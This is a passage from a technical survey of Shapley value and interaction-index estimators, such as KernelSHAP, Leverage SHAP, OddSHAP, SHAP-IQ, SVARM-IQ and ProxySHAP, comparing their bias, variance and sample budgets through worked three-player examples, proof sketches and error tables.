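subject to β₁ + … + βₙ = v(N) − v(∅). The outer sum runs over all coalitions except ∅ and N, and w(S) is the KernelSHAP weight given earlier, which is inversely proportional to C(n,|S|) · |S| · (n − |S|).

Covert and Lee write the solution in terms of two averages over these coalitions, both weighted by w. Let x(S) be a column of zeros and ones that marks the members of S. The matrix A is the average of x(S)x(S)ᵀ, and the vector b is the average of x(S)·(v(S) − v(∅)). Then

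β = A⁻¹(b − c·1)

where 1 is a column of ones and the number c makes the coefficients add up to v(N) − v(∅).

The entry of A for players i and j is the share of the total weight that falls on coalitions containing both, so computing A takes no model evaluations. In the three-player game, A has 1/2 on the diagonal and 1/6 elsewhere, and b is (3, 5/3, 2/3). To solve the equation, we triple b and then shift all entries equally to get the right total. Tripling gives (9, 5, 2), which adds up to 16 instead of the required 13, so we subtract 1 from each entry to get (8, 4, 1).

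KernelSHAP draws T coalitions with probabilities proportional to w and replaces A and b with their sample averages, Â and b̂. Both averages are unbiased and converge to A and b as T grows, so the estimate is consistent. It may be biased, however, because the average of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the averages. Covert and Lee's unbiased version uses the exact A and estimates only b. Its estimate is unbiased because it is linear in b̂, and this linearity also makes the method a reweighting estimator.

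Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, answer the question of KernelSHAP's bias with a technicality. At any sample size, the drawn coalitions may not determine a unique fit, and then there is no single estimate to average. In the three-player game, this happens when every draw comes from the same pair of complementary coalitions, which has a probability of about 1 in 20,000 after ten draws. The practical question is how large the bias is when the fit is unique.

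### Why the biased version is more accurate

Using the exact matrix A instead of the sampled Â usually makes the estimate worse. In the additive game where the players always add 8, 4 and 1, KernelSHAP is exact as soon as it has drawn two different coalitions that are not complements. The unbiased version has an expected squared error of 306/T in the same game. If the sample contains player 1 too often, Â and b̂ have matching errors, which cancel when KernelSHAP solves for the estimate. The unbiased version uses A, which doesn't match the sample, so the error in b̂ remains.

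This agrees with Covert and Lee's experiment on the census data, and they found the same pattern for other predictions and on two other datasets. The provably unbiased version had the higher measured bias because the average of 250 runs is still random. The measured squared bias therefore includes about 1/250 of the variance, which is larger for the unbiased version.

Mayer and Wüthrich supply the distribution that Covert and Lee could not derive. As T grows, KernelSHAP's error approaches a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance

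J⁻¹RJ⁻¹/T

where J is a version of A with the constraint on the sum built in, and R is the same average with each coalition's term multiplied by its squared residual. The residual r(S) is the amount by which v(S) differs from the best additive fit. KernelSHAP's variance therefore depends on how far the game is from additive, while the unbiased version's depends on the size of v itself. In the original three-player game, the totals are 87/T and 107/T.

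They checked the formula on a game with four features, v(S) = exp(Σ_{i∈S} aᵢ) − 1 with a = (−0.5, 0.1, 0.8, −0.2). Its exact Shapley values are about (−0.603, 0.119, 0.945, −0.240). They ran KernelSHAP 1,000 times at each of five sample sizes, from 256 to 65,536 draws, and kept only samples that gave a unique fit. The standard deviations fell in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of draws, and matched the formula even at 256 draws. But four features have only 14 coalitions other than ∅ and N, so 256 draws cover each about 18 times on average. In a typical application the sample contains a tiny fraction of the coalitions, and a result about the limit as T grows doesn't establish whether the formula holds for such a sample.

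### Leverage scores and the distance from additivity

A regression on a small sample can fail if the sample misses a row that the fit depends on. A row's leverage score measures this dependence. For a matrix X with rows xᵢ, the score is xᵢ(XᵀX)⁺xᵢᵀ, where ⁺ denotes a generalised inverse. A score of 1 means that no combination of the other rows can replace this one, and a score near 0 means that the others nearly determine it. Sampling rows in proportion to their scores is a standard way to approximate a large regression, but computing the scores normally requires a pass over all the rows, and this regression has 2ⁿ − 2 of them.

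*Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, by Musco and Witter, simplifies the calculation by subtracting |S|/n from every entry of x(S), which removes the constraint. The resulting vector has squared length |S|(n − |S|)/n. The product |S|(n − |S|) is also in the denominator of w(S), so it cancels, and the leverage score is exactly 1/C(n,|S|). The scores of all coalitions of one size add up to 1, so Leverage SHAP, the paper's method, can draw a size uniformly from 1 to n − 1 and then a random coalition of that size. KernelSHAP draws very small and very large coalitions more often. With 100 players, 19.5% of its draws have size 1 or 99, compared with 2% for Leverage SHAP.

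Leverage SHAP also evaluates each coalition's complement and never draws a coalition twice. Musco and Witter prove that a budget of order

n·log(n/δ) + n/(εδ)

is enough for the estimate φ̃ to have a regression loss at most 1 + ε times the minimum, with probability at least 1 − δ. The loss here is the weighted sum of squares over all coalitions, including those the method never evaluated.

A low loss is useful only if it implies a small error in the coefficients. Because φ minimises the loss, the excess loss of any other candidate is proportional to its squared distance from φ, with the same factor in every direction the constraint allows. Hence

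‖φ̃ − φ‖² ≤ ε·γ·‖φ‖²

where γ compares what the additive fit leaves unexplained with what it explains:

γ = Σ_S w(S)·r(S)² / Σ_S w(S)·[Σ_{i∈S} (φᵢ − φ̄)]²

and φ̄ is the average Shapley value. In an additive game γ is zero. In the three-player game the squared residuals add up to 87 and the squares in the denominator to 49.3, so γ is about 1.76.

Keeping the normalised squared error at a given level requires a smaller ε as γ grows, so the second term of the budget rises in proportion to γ. Musco and Witter found that error grew with γ for every regression method they tested, so this dependence on γ isn't an artefact of the proof. The guarantee is of limited use for planning because its constants are unspecified and the budget grows with 1/δ instead of log(1/δ).

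Musco and Witter compared the methods on eight datasets, with exact reference values from tree models. On the Communities and Crime data, with ten evaluations per player, the median normalised squared error was 0.088 for plain KernelSHAP, 0.016 for the optimised version in the SHAP software library and 0.009 for Leverage SHAP. The implementation they tested fixes the number of coalitions of each size, whereas in the proof this number is random. They believe that the guarantee still holds but have not proved it.

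### One proof for a family of estimators

*A Unified Framework for Provably Efficient Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Values* (Chen, Seshadri and colleagues, 2025) covers KernelSHAP and Leverage SHAP with one argument. Its framework produces twelve estimators from three choices: which of three distributions of coalition sizes to use, whether to sample with or without replacement, and whether to solve a regression or compute a reweighted average. The three size distributions are KernelSHAP's, the uniform one of Leverage SHAP, and a modified one that is the same as the optimal distribution of Li and colleagues.

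The proof for regression separates the two random parts of the estimate. With z(S) as the vector of reweighting factors from the averaging estimators, the equation that defines the regression estimate φ̂ becomes

M̂(φ̂ − φ) = (1/T) · Σₜ z(Sₜ)·r(Sₜ)

Here M̂ is a random matrix whose expected value acts as the identity on vectors whose entries sum to zero, and every possible error φ̂ − φ is such a vector.

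First, a concentration inequality for matrices shows that M̂ stays within 1/2 of the identity once T is of order n·log(n/δ) for the uniform and modified distributions. For KernelSHAP's distribution, T must be larger by a factor of log n. When M̂ is this close to the identity, the error φ̂ − φ is at most twice as long as the right-hand side. Second, the right-hand side is an average of independent vectors with mean zero. If V is the expected squared length of z(S)·r(S), the average has an expected squared length of V/T, so by Chebyshev's inequality it is shorter than ε/2 with high probability once T is of order V/(δε²). The sum of these two sample sizes is enough for both steps.

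The reweighted average needs no condition on a matrix, but its variance depends on the values of the game instead of the residuals. Chen and colleagues first subtract a multiple of coalition size from those values, usually the multiple (v(N) − v(∅))/n. In their tests on tree models, with exact reference values, regression was generally more accurate than the reweighted average. Sampling coalition sizes uniformly did slightly better than using the modified distribution and clearly better than using KernelSHAP's. They acknowledge that users can't calculate the budget that the guarantee requires, because V depends on unevaluated coalition values.

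They also construct a family of games that reverses this ranking. In its simplest member, a coalition that lacks exactly one player has value ((n − 1)/n)², a single player has value 1/n², and all other coalitions, including N, have value 0. By symmetry every Shapley value is zero. To leading order, the expected squared error multiplied by T is:

| Size distribution | 100 players | 10,000 players | Growth |
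|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (Leverage SHAP) | 96 | 9,996 | n |
| Modified | 28 | 311 | √n |
| KernelSHAP | 10 | 20 | log n |

Almost all of the error comes from coalitions that lack exactly one player. With 100 players, uniform sampling selects such a coalition about once in 99 draws and must then weight it heavily. KernelSHAP selects one about ten times as often.

Uniform sampling is thus worse than the modified distribution by a factor of order √n. Li and colleagues say the modified distribution is the worse one and attribute the gap to values that grow with n. The formulas of Chen and colleagues rule out a gap of order √n in that direction, because for large n the modified distribution's V is never more than about π/2 times that of uniform sampling. Growing values don't cause the gap, since no value in the game above exceeds 1. Other members of the family add a multiple of |S| to every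 value, and this term does grow with n, but the subtraction of a multiple of coalition size removes it.

The gap is still compatible with the bounds for games whose values stay below a fixed limit, even though those bounds differ by a factor of only log n between the two distributions. Each bound has to cover the worst game for its distribution. In this game, the error under uniform sampling comes close to its bound, while the error under the modified distribution stays far below its own, so the errors differ by more than the bounds do.

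### Pairing and the odd part of a game

Paired sampling reduced the error by a factor of about four or more in every sample-size experiment that Musco and Witter ran. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, explain why by splitting the game into two parts:

v_odd(S) = [v(S) − v(N∖S)]/2 and v_even(S) = [v(S) + v(N∖S)]/2

The even part of v takes the same value on a coalition and its complement, and all its Shapley values are zero. If player i joins S in one joining order, then i joins N∖(S ∪ {i}) in the reverse order. In an even game, these two marginal contributions are equal in size and opposite in sign, so they cancel. The Shapley values of v therefore depend only on its odd part.

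Pairing keeps the even part from distorting the regression. If the fit's error has an odd part o and an even part e, it is e + o on S and e − o on the complement. The squares of these errors sum to 2e² + 2o², which has no cross term, so the regression fits each part separately. Any two of the three complementary pairs in the three-player game illustrate this. For example, fitting to {1}, {2,3}, {3} and {1,2} gives (8.5, 3, 1.5), with a squared error of 1.5, whereas fitting to the unpaired coalitions {1}, {2} and {3} gave (7, 3, 3), with a squared error of 6.

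The remaining error comes from the value of 3 that all three players create together. Without it, any two pairs would give the exact answer. More generally, Mayer and Wüthrich prove that if players interact at most two at a time, paired KernelSHAP is exact with n − 1 linearly independent coalitions and their complements. In these games, permutation sampling is exact with one order and its reverse.

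Permutation sampling has a further advantage when a game splits into separate blocks of players. In a five-player example, players 1 and 2 interact only with each other, and the other three have more complex interactions among themselves. One order and its reverse gave the exact values for players 1 and 2. Paired KernelSHAP estimated −0.859 instead of −0.815 for player 1, even with 100 random pairs from a game that has only 30 coalitions other than ∅ and N. But the same two orders gave player 4 a value of 1.48 instead of 0.60. In a ten-player game without separate blocks, permutation sampling had the lower variance per pair, but KernelSHAP did better per evaluation because its pairs take two evaluations each instead of 20.

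The odd part also helps explain why KernelSHAP without pairing has only a small bias. Replacing every coalition in a sample with its complement gives an equally likely sample. This replacement leaves M̂ unchanged and reverses the sign of the error from the even part of the residual, so that error averages to zero. Only the odd part can cause bias, and the residual has no odd part in a game whose interactions involve at most two players.

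Pairing has a price, because two evaluations buy only one independent draw. For a fixed budget, Li and colleagues derive exactly when the exchange pays off for reweighted averages. With their optimal size distribution, pairing lowers the mean squared error if and only if

nD*·E[v(S)·v(N∖S)] + ‖φ′‖² > 0

where φ′ is again the vector of Shapley values after subtracting (v(N) − v(∅))/n from each. The condition always holds if v never changes sign and the Shapley values are not all equal, so pairing helps when the values are probabilities. In the three-player game at least one coalition in each pair has value 0, so the first term is zero and the second is 24.7. Pairing lowers the error from 107/T to 83/T.

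Pairing stops helping after the constant 3 is subtracted from every value. Subtraction alone lowers the error to 53/T. The average product in the condition is then −9 and the left-hand side is −29.3, so adding pairing raises the error back to 83/T. Subtraction removes part of the even component, while pairing removes all of it but needs twice as many evaluations per sample. Applying pairing directly to Adalina cancels the effect of its running average, so Li and colleagues recommend running Adalina on the odd part of the game instead.

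Covert and Lee had proved a weaker result. Pairing helps their unbiased estimator in every direction if a certain matrix has no negative eigenvalues, but they could show only that its diagonal entries are nonnegative for every game. Those diagonal entries concern the estimate of b. Solving for the Shapley values mixes the components of b, so pairing can still make the estimated Shapley values worse.

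For regression, the same calculation applies to leading order with the residual r in place of v. The unpaired error is proportional to E[r_odd²] + E[r_even²], and the paired error to 2·E[r_odd²]. Pairing therefore reduces the error when the even part of the residual is larger than the odd part, and at worst doubles it. In the three-player game, E[r_even²] is 14.25 and E[r_odd²] is 0.25, so pairing lowers KernelSHAP's error from 87/T to 3/T. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that pairing never increases KernelSHAP's asymptotic variance, but they compare T pairs with T single coalitions, so the paired version uses twice as many coalitions.

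### Surrogates beyond the additive fit

If the residual determines the error, a surrogate that fits the game more closely should reduce the error. PolySHAP replaces the additive function with a polynomial that has a coefficient α_K for each chosen group K of players and adds α_K whenever all members of K are present. Splitting each coefficient equally among the members of its group gives the polynomial's Shapley values, as in the shortcut for the three-player game.

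Fumagalli and colleagues explain that the best weighted fit by such a polynomial has the same Shapley values as the game itself, even if the fit is poor. Least squares projects the game onto a set of simpler functions. If the polynomials include all additive functions, projecting first onto them and then onto additive functions gives the same result as projecting onto additive functions directly. PolySHAP is therefore consistent without a separate correction.

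Fitting interactions among larger groups is difficult because there are so many terms. With 101 players there are 166,650 groups of three, and the time to solve the regression grows with the square of the number of terms. Pairing avoids some of this computation. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that, for odd k, a paired fit with groups of up to k players gives the same Shapley values as a paired fit with groups of up to k + 1. For example, a paired additive fit (k = 1) gives the same Shapley values as a paired fit that includes all pairwise interactions.

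The OddSHAP estimator keeps only terms that can affect the Shapley values. Each term is a function that equals 1 if a coalition contains an even number of a group's members and −1 if it contains an odd number. The function is odd exactly when the group has an odd number of members. OddSHAP evaluates paired coalitions, fits an ensemble of decision trees to find the most important groups of odd size, then solves a regression with terms for those groups and the single players. It allows about one regression term for every ten evaluations. If the budget is too small to include terms for all the single players, it returns the Shapley values of the tree ensemble.

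RegressionMSR, the tree-based version of the surrogate method by Witter and colleagues, relies on the reweighted correction for consistency. The correction is needed because a tree ensemble has no projection property like PolySHAP's, so the ensemble's Shapley values can stay wrong however many coalitions it is trained on.

Fumagalli and colleagues compared these methods on eight games with exact reference values and about 100 evaluations per player. On crime data with 101 features, the mean squared errors were:

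| Method | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Tree ensemble without correction | 5.3 |
| Permutation sampling | 2.7 |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.75 |
| RegressionMSR | 0.56 |
| OddSHAP | 0.13 |

The correction reduced the tree ensemble's error by a factor of more than nine. RegressionMSR was slightly more accurate than OddSHAP on the two neural networks in the comparison, which had 14 and 16 players. With 10,000 evaluations, OddSHAP's error fell as it added interactions, then rose once there were too many to estimate reliably.

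### A common error formula

The leading error that averages and regressions have in common can be written out. For an estimator that draws T independent coalitions from a distribution q, Liu and colleagues show that

φ̂ − φ = (1/T) · Σₜ { z(Sₜ)·[v(Sₜ) − h(Sₜ)] − φ′(v − h) } + remainder

where h is the estimator's surrogate and φ′(v − h) is the expected value of the first term. The leading mean squared error is V(q,h)/T, where V(q,h) is the sum over players of the variance of zᵢ(S)·[v(S) − h(S)].

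KernelSHAP and Leverage SHAP have the best additive fit as their surrogate, and PolySHAP has the best polynomial. Stratified averages such as those in SVARM also have one, although no step of the algorithm fits it: within each group of coalitions, it reproduces the average weighted value. For the three-player game, the formula gives these errors without pairing:

| Surrogate | Estimator | Squared error × T |
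|---|---|---|
| Zero | Unbiased KernelSHAP | 107 |
| Average value, 3 | Adalina | 53 |
| Best additive fit | KernelSHAP | 87 |
| Best additive fit minus 3.5 | Regression-adjusted average | 13.5 |

KernelSHAP does worse than subtracting a constant here because its fit has to match v(∅) and v(N). The values of the other six coalitions all lie below the fitted ones, by 3.5 on average. Lowering the surrogate by that amount leaves its Shapley values unchanged and removes most of the variance. Least squares gives the surrogate that fits best under the weights w, which need not be the one that minimises the error of the estimate.

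The formula is useful only if the remainder becomes negligible at budgets well below 2ⁿ. Liu and colleagues show that it does for games with bounded values and a leading error that is not unusually small. For the whole vector of Shapley values, a budget of order n(log n)² is enough for Leverage SHAP and n(log n)⁴ for KernelSHAP. For a single player, a budget of order n·log n is enough for the one-for-all estimator and n(log n)² for stratified SVARM. The constants are unspecified. With 100 players and a constant of 1, the sufficient budget would be about 45,000 evaluations for KernelSHAP and 2,100 for Leverage SHAP. The formula may also be accurate at smaller budgets, because these conditions are only sufficient. It can't predict the error when the surrogate matches the game exactly, because the leading term is then zero.

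Liu and colleagues use V(q,h) to design an estimator called EASE. It uses part of the budget to draw a pilot sample, from which it estimates V for different choices of q and h. To keep the search manageable, it gives coalitions of the same size the same probability. The algorithm alternates between improving the surrogate for a fixed distribution and improving the distribution for a fixed surrogate, which lowers the estimated V at each step. It then draws new coalitions from the chosen distribution and refits the surrogate to minimise the estimated error. The final estimate corrects each surrogate only with coalitions that were not used to fit it, which keeps the estimate unbiased. In their experiments, EASE had a lower mean squared error than existing estimators at the same budget.

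## Why interactions need more samples

The two three-player games with Shapley values (8, 4, 1) differ only in how the players combine, which is what an interaction index measures. Most of the estimators described so far extend to interactions, but their errors grow quickly with the number of players in the interaction.

### From marginal contributions to interactions

In the original game, player 2 adds nothing without player 1, and 6 or 9 with player 1. The interaction of players i and j is the amount by which the presence of one changes the marginal contribution of the other. For a coalition S that contains neither, it is

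v(S ∪ {i,j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

A positive number means that the two are worth more together than separately, and a negative one that they overlap. The discrete derivative extends this to any set K of k players:

Δ_K v(S) = Σ_{L ⊆ K} (−1)^(k − |L|) · v(S ∪ L)

The derivative for an interaction of order k combines 2^k coalition values. For k = 1, it is the ordinary marginal contribution.

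The Shapley interaction index, which Grabisch and Roubens introduced in 1999, averages the derivative over all coalitions of the other players:

I(K) = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖K} [ |S|! (n − |S| − k)! / (n − k + 1)! ] · Δ_K v(S)

Every coalition size from 0 to n − k gets the same total weight, divided equally among the coalitions of that size. For a single player (k = 1), these weights give the Shapley value.

In the three-player game, the derivative for players 1 and 2 depends only on whether player 3 is present. It is 10 − 4 − 0 + 0 = 6 without player 3 and 13 − 4 − 0 + 0 = 9 with player 3, so the index is the average, 7.5. The index is 1.5 for each of the other two pairs and 3 for all three players together. All of these values are zero in the additive game.

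These scores don't add up to the value of the full coalition, because the Shapley values alone already add up to 13 and the pairs add another 10.5. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) proposes an index whose scores do. It fits a polynomial with a term for each group of up to ℓ players, using the KernelSHAP weights and matching v(∅) and v(N) exactly, and takes the coefficients as the scores. With ℓ = 2, the three-player game gets 3.5, −0.5 and −0.5 for the single players and 7.5, 1.5 and 1.5 for the pairs, which add up to 13.

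The two indices agree on the pairs here but generally differ in larger games. In an example from Tsai and colleagues, eleven people work on a task that needs at least two. Each person adds 1, and friction within each pair subtracts 0.1. The Shapley interaction index of every pair is exactly 0, because the jump in value when a second person joins cancels the friction. Faith-Shap gives less weight to very small and very large coalitions, and its value for each pair is −0.091. An estimate of one index therefore can't be scored against a reference for the other.

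### One weighted average for every interaction

Permutation sampling is wasteful for interactions because a joining order gives information about a set of players only if they join one directly after another. With 20 players, one order updates the estimates for 19 of the 190 pairs and 18 of the 1,140 triples.

Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues (2023), in *SHAP-IQ*, avoid this by expanding the discrete derivatives. Any coalition S splits in exactly one way into members of K and other players, so v(S) appears exactly once in the expanded sum:

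I(K) = Σ_{S ⊆ N} c_K(S) · v(S), with c_K(S) = (−1)^(k − |S ∩ K|) · w(|S∖K|)

where w is the weight from the definition of the index. For players 1 and 2, the coefficient is 1/2 if S contains both or neither of them and −1/2 if it contains just one. This gives (0 + 0 + 10 + 13)/2 − (4 + 0 + 4 + 0)/2 = 7.5 again.

The coalition values no longer depend on K; only the coefficients do. SHAP-IQ draws T coalitions, each with probability q(S), and averages v(S)·c_K(S)/q(S). One evaluation updates the estimate for every interaction of every order. The expected value of a term is the sum of q(S) · v(S)·c_K(S)/q(S) over all S. The probabilities cancel, leaving I(K), so the estimate is unbiased. If one term has variance σ², Chebyshev's inequality gives

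P(|Î(K) − I(K)| > ε) ≤ σ²/(Tε²)

SHAP-IQ uses the reweighting estimator again. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that this estimator is identical to unbiased KernelSHAP for single players when it uses KernelSHAP's sampling distribution. It has the same weakness, a variance that depends on the squared coalition values, so SHAP-IQ first subtracts v(∅) from every value. When the budget allows, SHAP-IQ also evaluates the smallest and largest coalitions exactly.

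The three-player game already shows the error growing with the order. With coalitions drawn uniformly from all eight, the plain reweighted average gives:

| Order | Number of scores | Total squared error × T | Normalised squared error × T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 546 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 3 | 1,745 | 29 |
| 3 | 1 | 2,399 | 267 |

The normalised error grows faster than the total because the higher-order scores are smaller.

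In one test, Fumagalli and colleagues left out the sampled part of SHAP-IQ and used only the coalitions evaluated exactly. When they combined scores up to order 4 into a single explanation, this biased version was more accurate than the unbiased one. The noise from sampling was evidently larger than the bias from ignoring the middle-sized coalitions.

Pair interactions also depend only on the even part of the game, which has no effect on Shapley values. This is because, for an interaction among k players, a coalition and its complement have coefficients of equal size, with the same sign if k is even and opposite signs if k is odd. Paired sampling therefore cancels any constant offset in v when the target is a Shapley value, but not when it is a pair interaction. OddSHAP can't estimate pair interactions because it keeps only odd terms.

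### How the variance grows with the order

Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, derive the growth rate for the plain reweighted average. They assume that the estimator draws a coalition size uniformly from 0 to n, then a coalition uniformly from those of that size. If no coalition value exceeds C in absolute terms, the variance of one interaction estimate is at most C²Γ/T, where

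Γ = Σ_S c_K(S)²/q(S)

For fixed k, Γ is of order log n for a single player and n^(k−1) for an interaction of order k ≥ 2.

The growth comes mainly from a few rare coalitions. The coalition K itself has a large coefficient, 1/(n − k + 1), but is only one of C(n,k) coalitions of its size. For a triple among 20 players, the estimator draws it about once in 24,000 draws and then multiplies its value by 1,330. The same is true of the coalition of all players outside K. These two coalitions account for more than a third of Γ.

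The proof also contains an exact formula for Γ, which shows how far the growth rate alone can mislead. The last column gives the number of evaluations that guarantees a standard error (the square root of the variance) of 0.01 when v is a probability, after subtracting 1/2 from every value so that C = 1/2:

| Players | Order | Growth rate | Γ | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | log n = 3.0 | 7.6 | 18,900 |
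| 20 | 2 | n = 20 | 58 | 144,000 |
| 20 | 3 | n² = 400 | 395 | 989,000 |
| 100 | 1 | log n = 4.6 | 10.5 | 26,200 |
| 100 | 2 | n = 100 | 223 | 558,000 |
| 100 | 3 | n² = 10,000 | 5,770 | 14.4 million |

With 20 players, a triple needs about 7 times as many evaluations as a pair. The growth rate n^(k−1) alone would give a factor of 20, but the constant in front of it falls from about 2 for pairs to about 1/2 for triples. The guarantee for a triple still takes nearly as many evaluations as computing every interaction exactly by enumeration.

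Small changes to the estimator can matter as much as the order of the interaction. For example, an estimator can evaluate all coalitions with at most k or at least n − k members exactly and sample only the remaining sizes. For 20 players, this reduces Γ from 58 to 20 for pairs, using 422 exact evaluations, and from 395 to 81 for triples, using 2,702.

Thies and colleagues show that the growth rates can't be improved for this estimator, because the game with v(S) = 1 for every coalition attains them. All interactions in this game are zero, and SHAP-IQ would find them without error because it subtracts v(∅). The rates still hold with this subtraction, since changing only v(∅) to 0 restores nearly all of the variance. But subtracting the average value instead would remove most of it, and the lower bound doesn't cover other estimators.

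Part of the growth comes from estimating all interactions from the same sample. If the estimator draws coalitions in proportion to the weights for one particular K, the variance is at most 4^k·C²/T, whatever the number of players. For a triple among 100 players, this reduces the factor multiplying C²/T from 5,770 to 64. A user interested in one suspected interaction can therefore estimate it with far fewer samples than all 161,700 triples would need.

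### Stratification and regression

*SVARM-IQ* (Kolpaczki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) extends the stratified version of SVARM from single players to interactions. For each set of players K, it groups coalitions by which members of K they contain and how many other players they contain. Every coalition belongs to exactly one group for each K, so one evaluation still updates the estimates of all the interactions.

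Kolpaczki and colleagues prove that the estimates are unbiased and bound their variance. For pairs, the bound on the mean squared error is

(2/T′) · Σ (variance within each group)

where T′ is the budget left after the preliminary steps and the sum runs over the groups that are sampled. With 20 players there are 68 such groups for each pair if only the sizes 0, 1, 19 and 20 are computed exactly. An average within-group variance of 0.01 then gives 1.4/T′, compared with 14/T from the table's Γ for a probability.

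For k ≥ 3, the factor of 2 becomes n^(k−1). A triple among 20 players has 134 sampled groups, and the same within-group variance gives 536/T′, far worse than the 99/T of plain reweighting. Much of this gap comes from the proof. The bound for pairs uses a size distribution designed for them, and the general argument would have made that bound ten times larger. Kolpaczki and colleagues expect that similar work would tighten the bounds for orders 3 and 4.

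The proofs also require a warm-up that evaluates a separate coalition for every sampled group of every K. The standard algorithm sensibly leaves it out. In one demonstration, SVARM-IQ explained an image classifier with 16 image patches as players. With 5,000 evaluations, its scores for patches and pairs were hard to tell apart from the exact ones by eye. The warm-up for the pairs and the exact sizes would together have taken at least 5,554 evaluations, so the guarantee doesn't cover this run. In tests on the same kind of classifier and on a language model with 14 words as players, SVARM-IQ was more accurate than SHAP-IQ and permutation sampling for both pairs and triples.

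Regression extends to interactions less easily. *KernelSHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) fits one order at a time. It first estimates the Shapley values as KernelSHAP does, subtracts the additive fit from the sampled values, then fits the pairs to what remains. For each pair, this second fit subtracts half the interaction from the predicted value of every coalition that contains exactly one of the pair's members, because each player's Shapley value already includes a share of what the pair earns together. With the exact scores, this correction reduces the errors of the additive fit in the three-player game from 4, 4, 1, 2, 5 and 5 to 0.5 for every coalition.

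Fumagalli and colleagues prove that the best weighted fit over all coalitions gives exactly the Shapley interaction index for pairs in games with at least four players. This holds in the limit as the weight on coalitions with fewer than two or more than n − 2 members keeps growing. For triples and larger groups, they have only a conjecture, which they checked numerically. Neither the proof nor the conjecture bounds the error at a finite budget. Errors in lower orders also carry over to higher ones, because each order is fitted to the residuals of the orders below it.

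A simpler variant fits all orders in a single regression. It was often accurate at small budgets, but for pairs it converges to the wrong values. A comparison that stops at a small budget could therefore favour a method whose error would remain even with more evaluations. The consistent version beat all the sampling methods on bike rental and housing data. On a language model it was about as accurate as SVARM-IQ for pairs and more accurate for triples.

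A regression also needs at least as many evaluated coalitions as it has unknowns. With 100 players there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, so KernelSHAP-IQ can't estimate the triples from 100,000 evaluated coalitions. The choice of index also limits which methods can be used. According to the overview by Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues (2024), KernelSHAP-IQ in *shapiq*, a software library for interactions, covers the Shapley interaction index but not Faith-Shap, which has its own regression. SHAP-IQ and SVARM-IQ can estimate Faith-Shap only for groups of the maximum size ℓ.

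### When to correct a surrogate

Tree ensembles avoid fitting one unknown per interaction. ProxySPEX, published in 2025, fits boosted decision trees to the sampled values and rewrites them as a sum of Fourier terms, the same odd and even functions that OddSHAP uses. The number of terms can grow as 4^d with tree depth d, so ProxySPEX keeps only the fewest that account for 95% of the sum of squared coefficients. It then refits those terms to the data and converts them into interactions. Its output describes the fitted function, which may differ from v.

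Thies and colleagues address both problems with ProxySHAP, which extends the surrogate method of Witter and colleagues from single players to interactions. It computes the interactions of the surrogate f exactly from the trees and can estimate those of the residual v − f with the reweighted average.

The exact part needs only one pass over the leaves. A leaf with value c applies to coalitions that contain every player in a set R and none in a set L. If K lies within R ∪ L, the leaf contributes

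± c / [(a + b + 1) · C(a + b, a)]

where a and b are the numbers of players in R and L outside K, and the sign is negative if an odd number of K's members are in L. Otherwise it contributes nothing. The three-player game is itself a tree that splits on player 1, then 2, then 3. For players 1 and 2, the leaf for {1,2} without player 3 contributes 10/2, the leaf for all three players contributes 13/2, and the leaf for player 1 without player 2 contributes −4, which again gives 7.5. In tests, this was usually between twice and more than 10,000 times as fast as extracting the Fourier terms.

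The residual correction removes the surrogate's bias but adds variance. By the theorem, the added variance is at most Γ/T times the square of the largest residual. Suppose no residual exceeds 0.05 and the surrogate is wrong by 0.01 on a typical interaction. The bound then guarantees an improvement only if T exceeds 25Γ, which is about 1,400 evaluations for pairs and 9,900 for triples with 20 players, and about 5,600 and 144,000 with 100 players. A better surrogate doesn't necessarily make the correction more worthwhile, because it reduces the bias that the correction removes as well as the residuals.

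Thies and colleagues measured the effect of the correction on 32 tabular datasets. It reliably improved estimates of Shapley values. For pairs, it helped in games with up to 90 players if the budget was large enough, but for triples it made the estimates worse in games with more than 30 players, even at large budgets. They recommend the correction for games with fewer than 30 players, or when the budget is far above n^(k−1). In medium-sized games, the budget condition was met only with more than 10,000 evaluations, although n^(k−1) is only 50 for pairs among 50 players.

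The theorem assumes a fixed game, so it doesn't strictly apply to ProxySHAP as they run it. They use the same coalitions to fit the surrogate and to estimate the residual, so the residual game depends on the sample. Residuals also tend to be smaller on the fitted coalitions than elsewhere, which can leave some of the bias uncorrected. Using separate coalitions for the two steps would make the theorem apply to the correction, but it gave less accurate estimates in their tests because each step had less data.

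Across 54 datasets with exact reference values, ProxySHAP with a tree surrogate had the lowest error in most cases, although many of the explained models were themselves tree ensembles, which may favour a tree surrogate. KernelSHAP-IQ was sometimes better for pairs in games with about 30 players when the budget was large. In five games, using SHAP-IQ, SVARM-IQ or KernelSHAP-IQ for the correction gave similar results for pairs.

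### The cost of an interaction reference

A number of samples that is enough to estimate a game's Shapley values accurately can still give poor estimates of its interactions. Suppose the reference values for a 100-player game come from a million draws of the plain reweighted average, and v is a probability. The standard error is then at most 0.0016 for a single player, 0.0075 for a pair and 0.038 for a triple. Matching the single-player bound would take about 21 million draws for pairs and 550 million for triples.

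Even an error of 0.0075 matters when there are 4,950 pairs. If the errors were normal and as large as the bound allows, about ten pairs would have a reference score beyond ±0.023 even if no players interacted. Papers on interactions often report how many of the ten strongest interactions a method finds. The SVARM-IQ and KernelSHAP-IQ papers use this measure with exact references. With a noisy reference, a method could lose points for failing to reproduce sampling errors.

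A more accurate estimator would need fewer draws, but the reduction can differ between interaction orders, as it does for the residual correction. A reference built by sampling therefore needs a separate error estimate for each order. In small games, enumeration avoids sampling error because the same 2^n coalition values give the exact interactions of every order.

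## Reference values that can be computed exactly

Enumeration gives exact reference values for any small game. All other exact references require a game with a special form, so the choice of reference also determines which games a comparison can include.

### Enumerating every coalition

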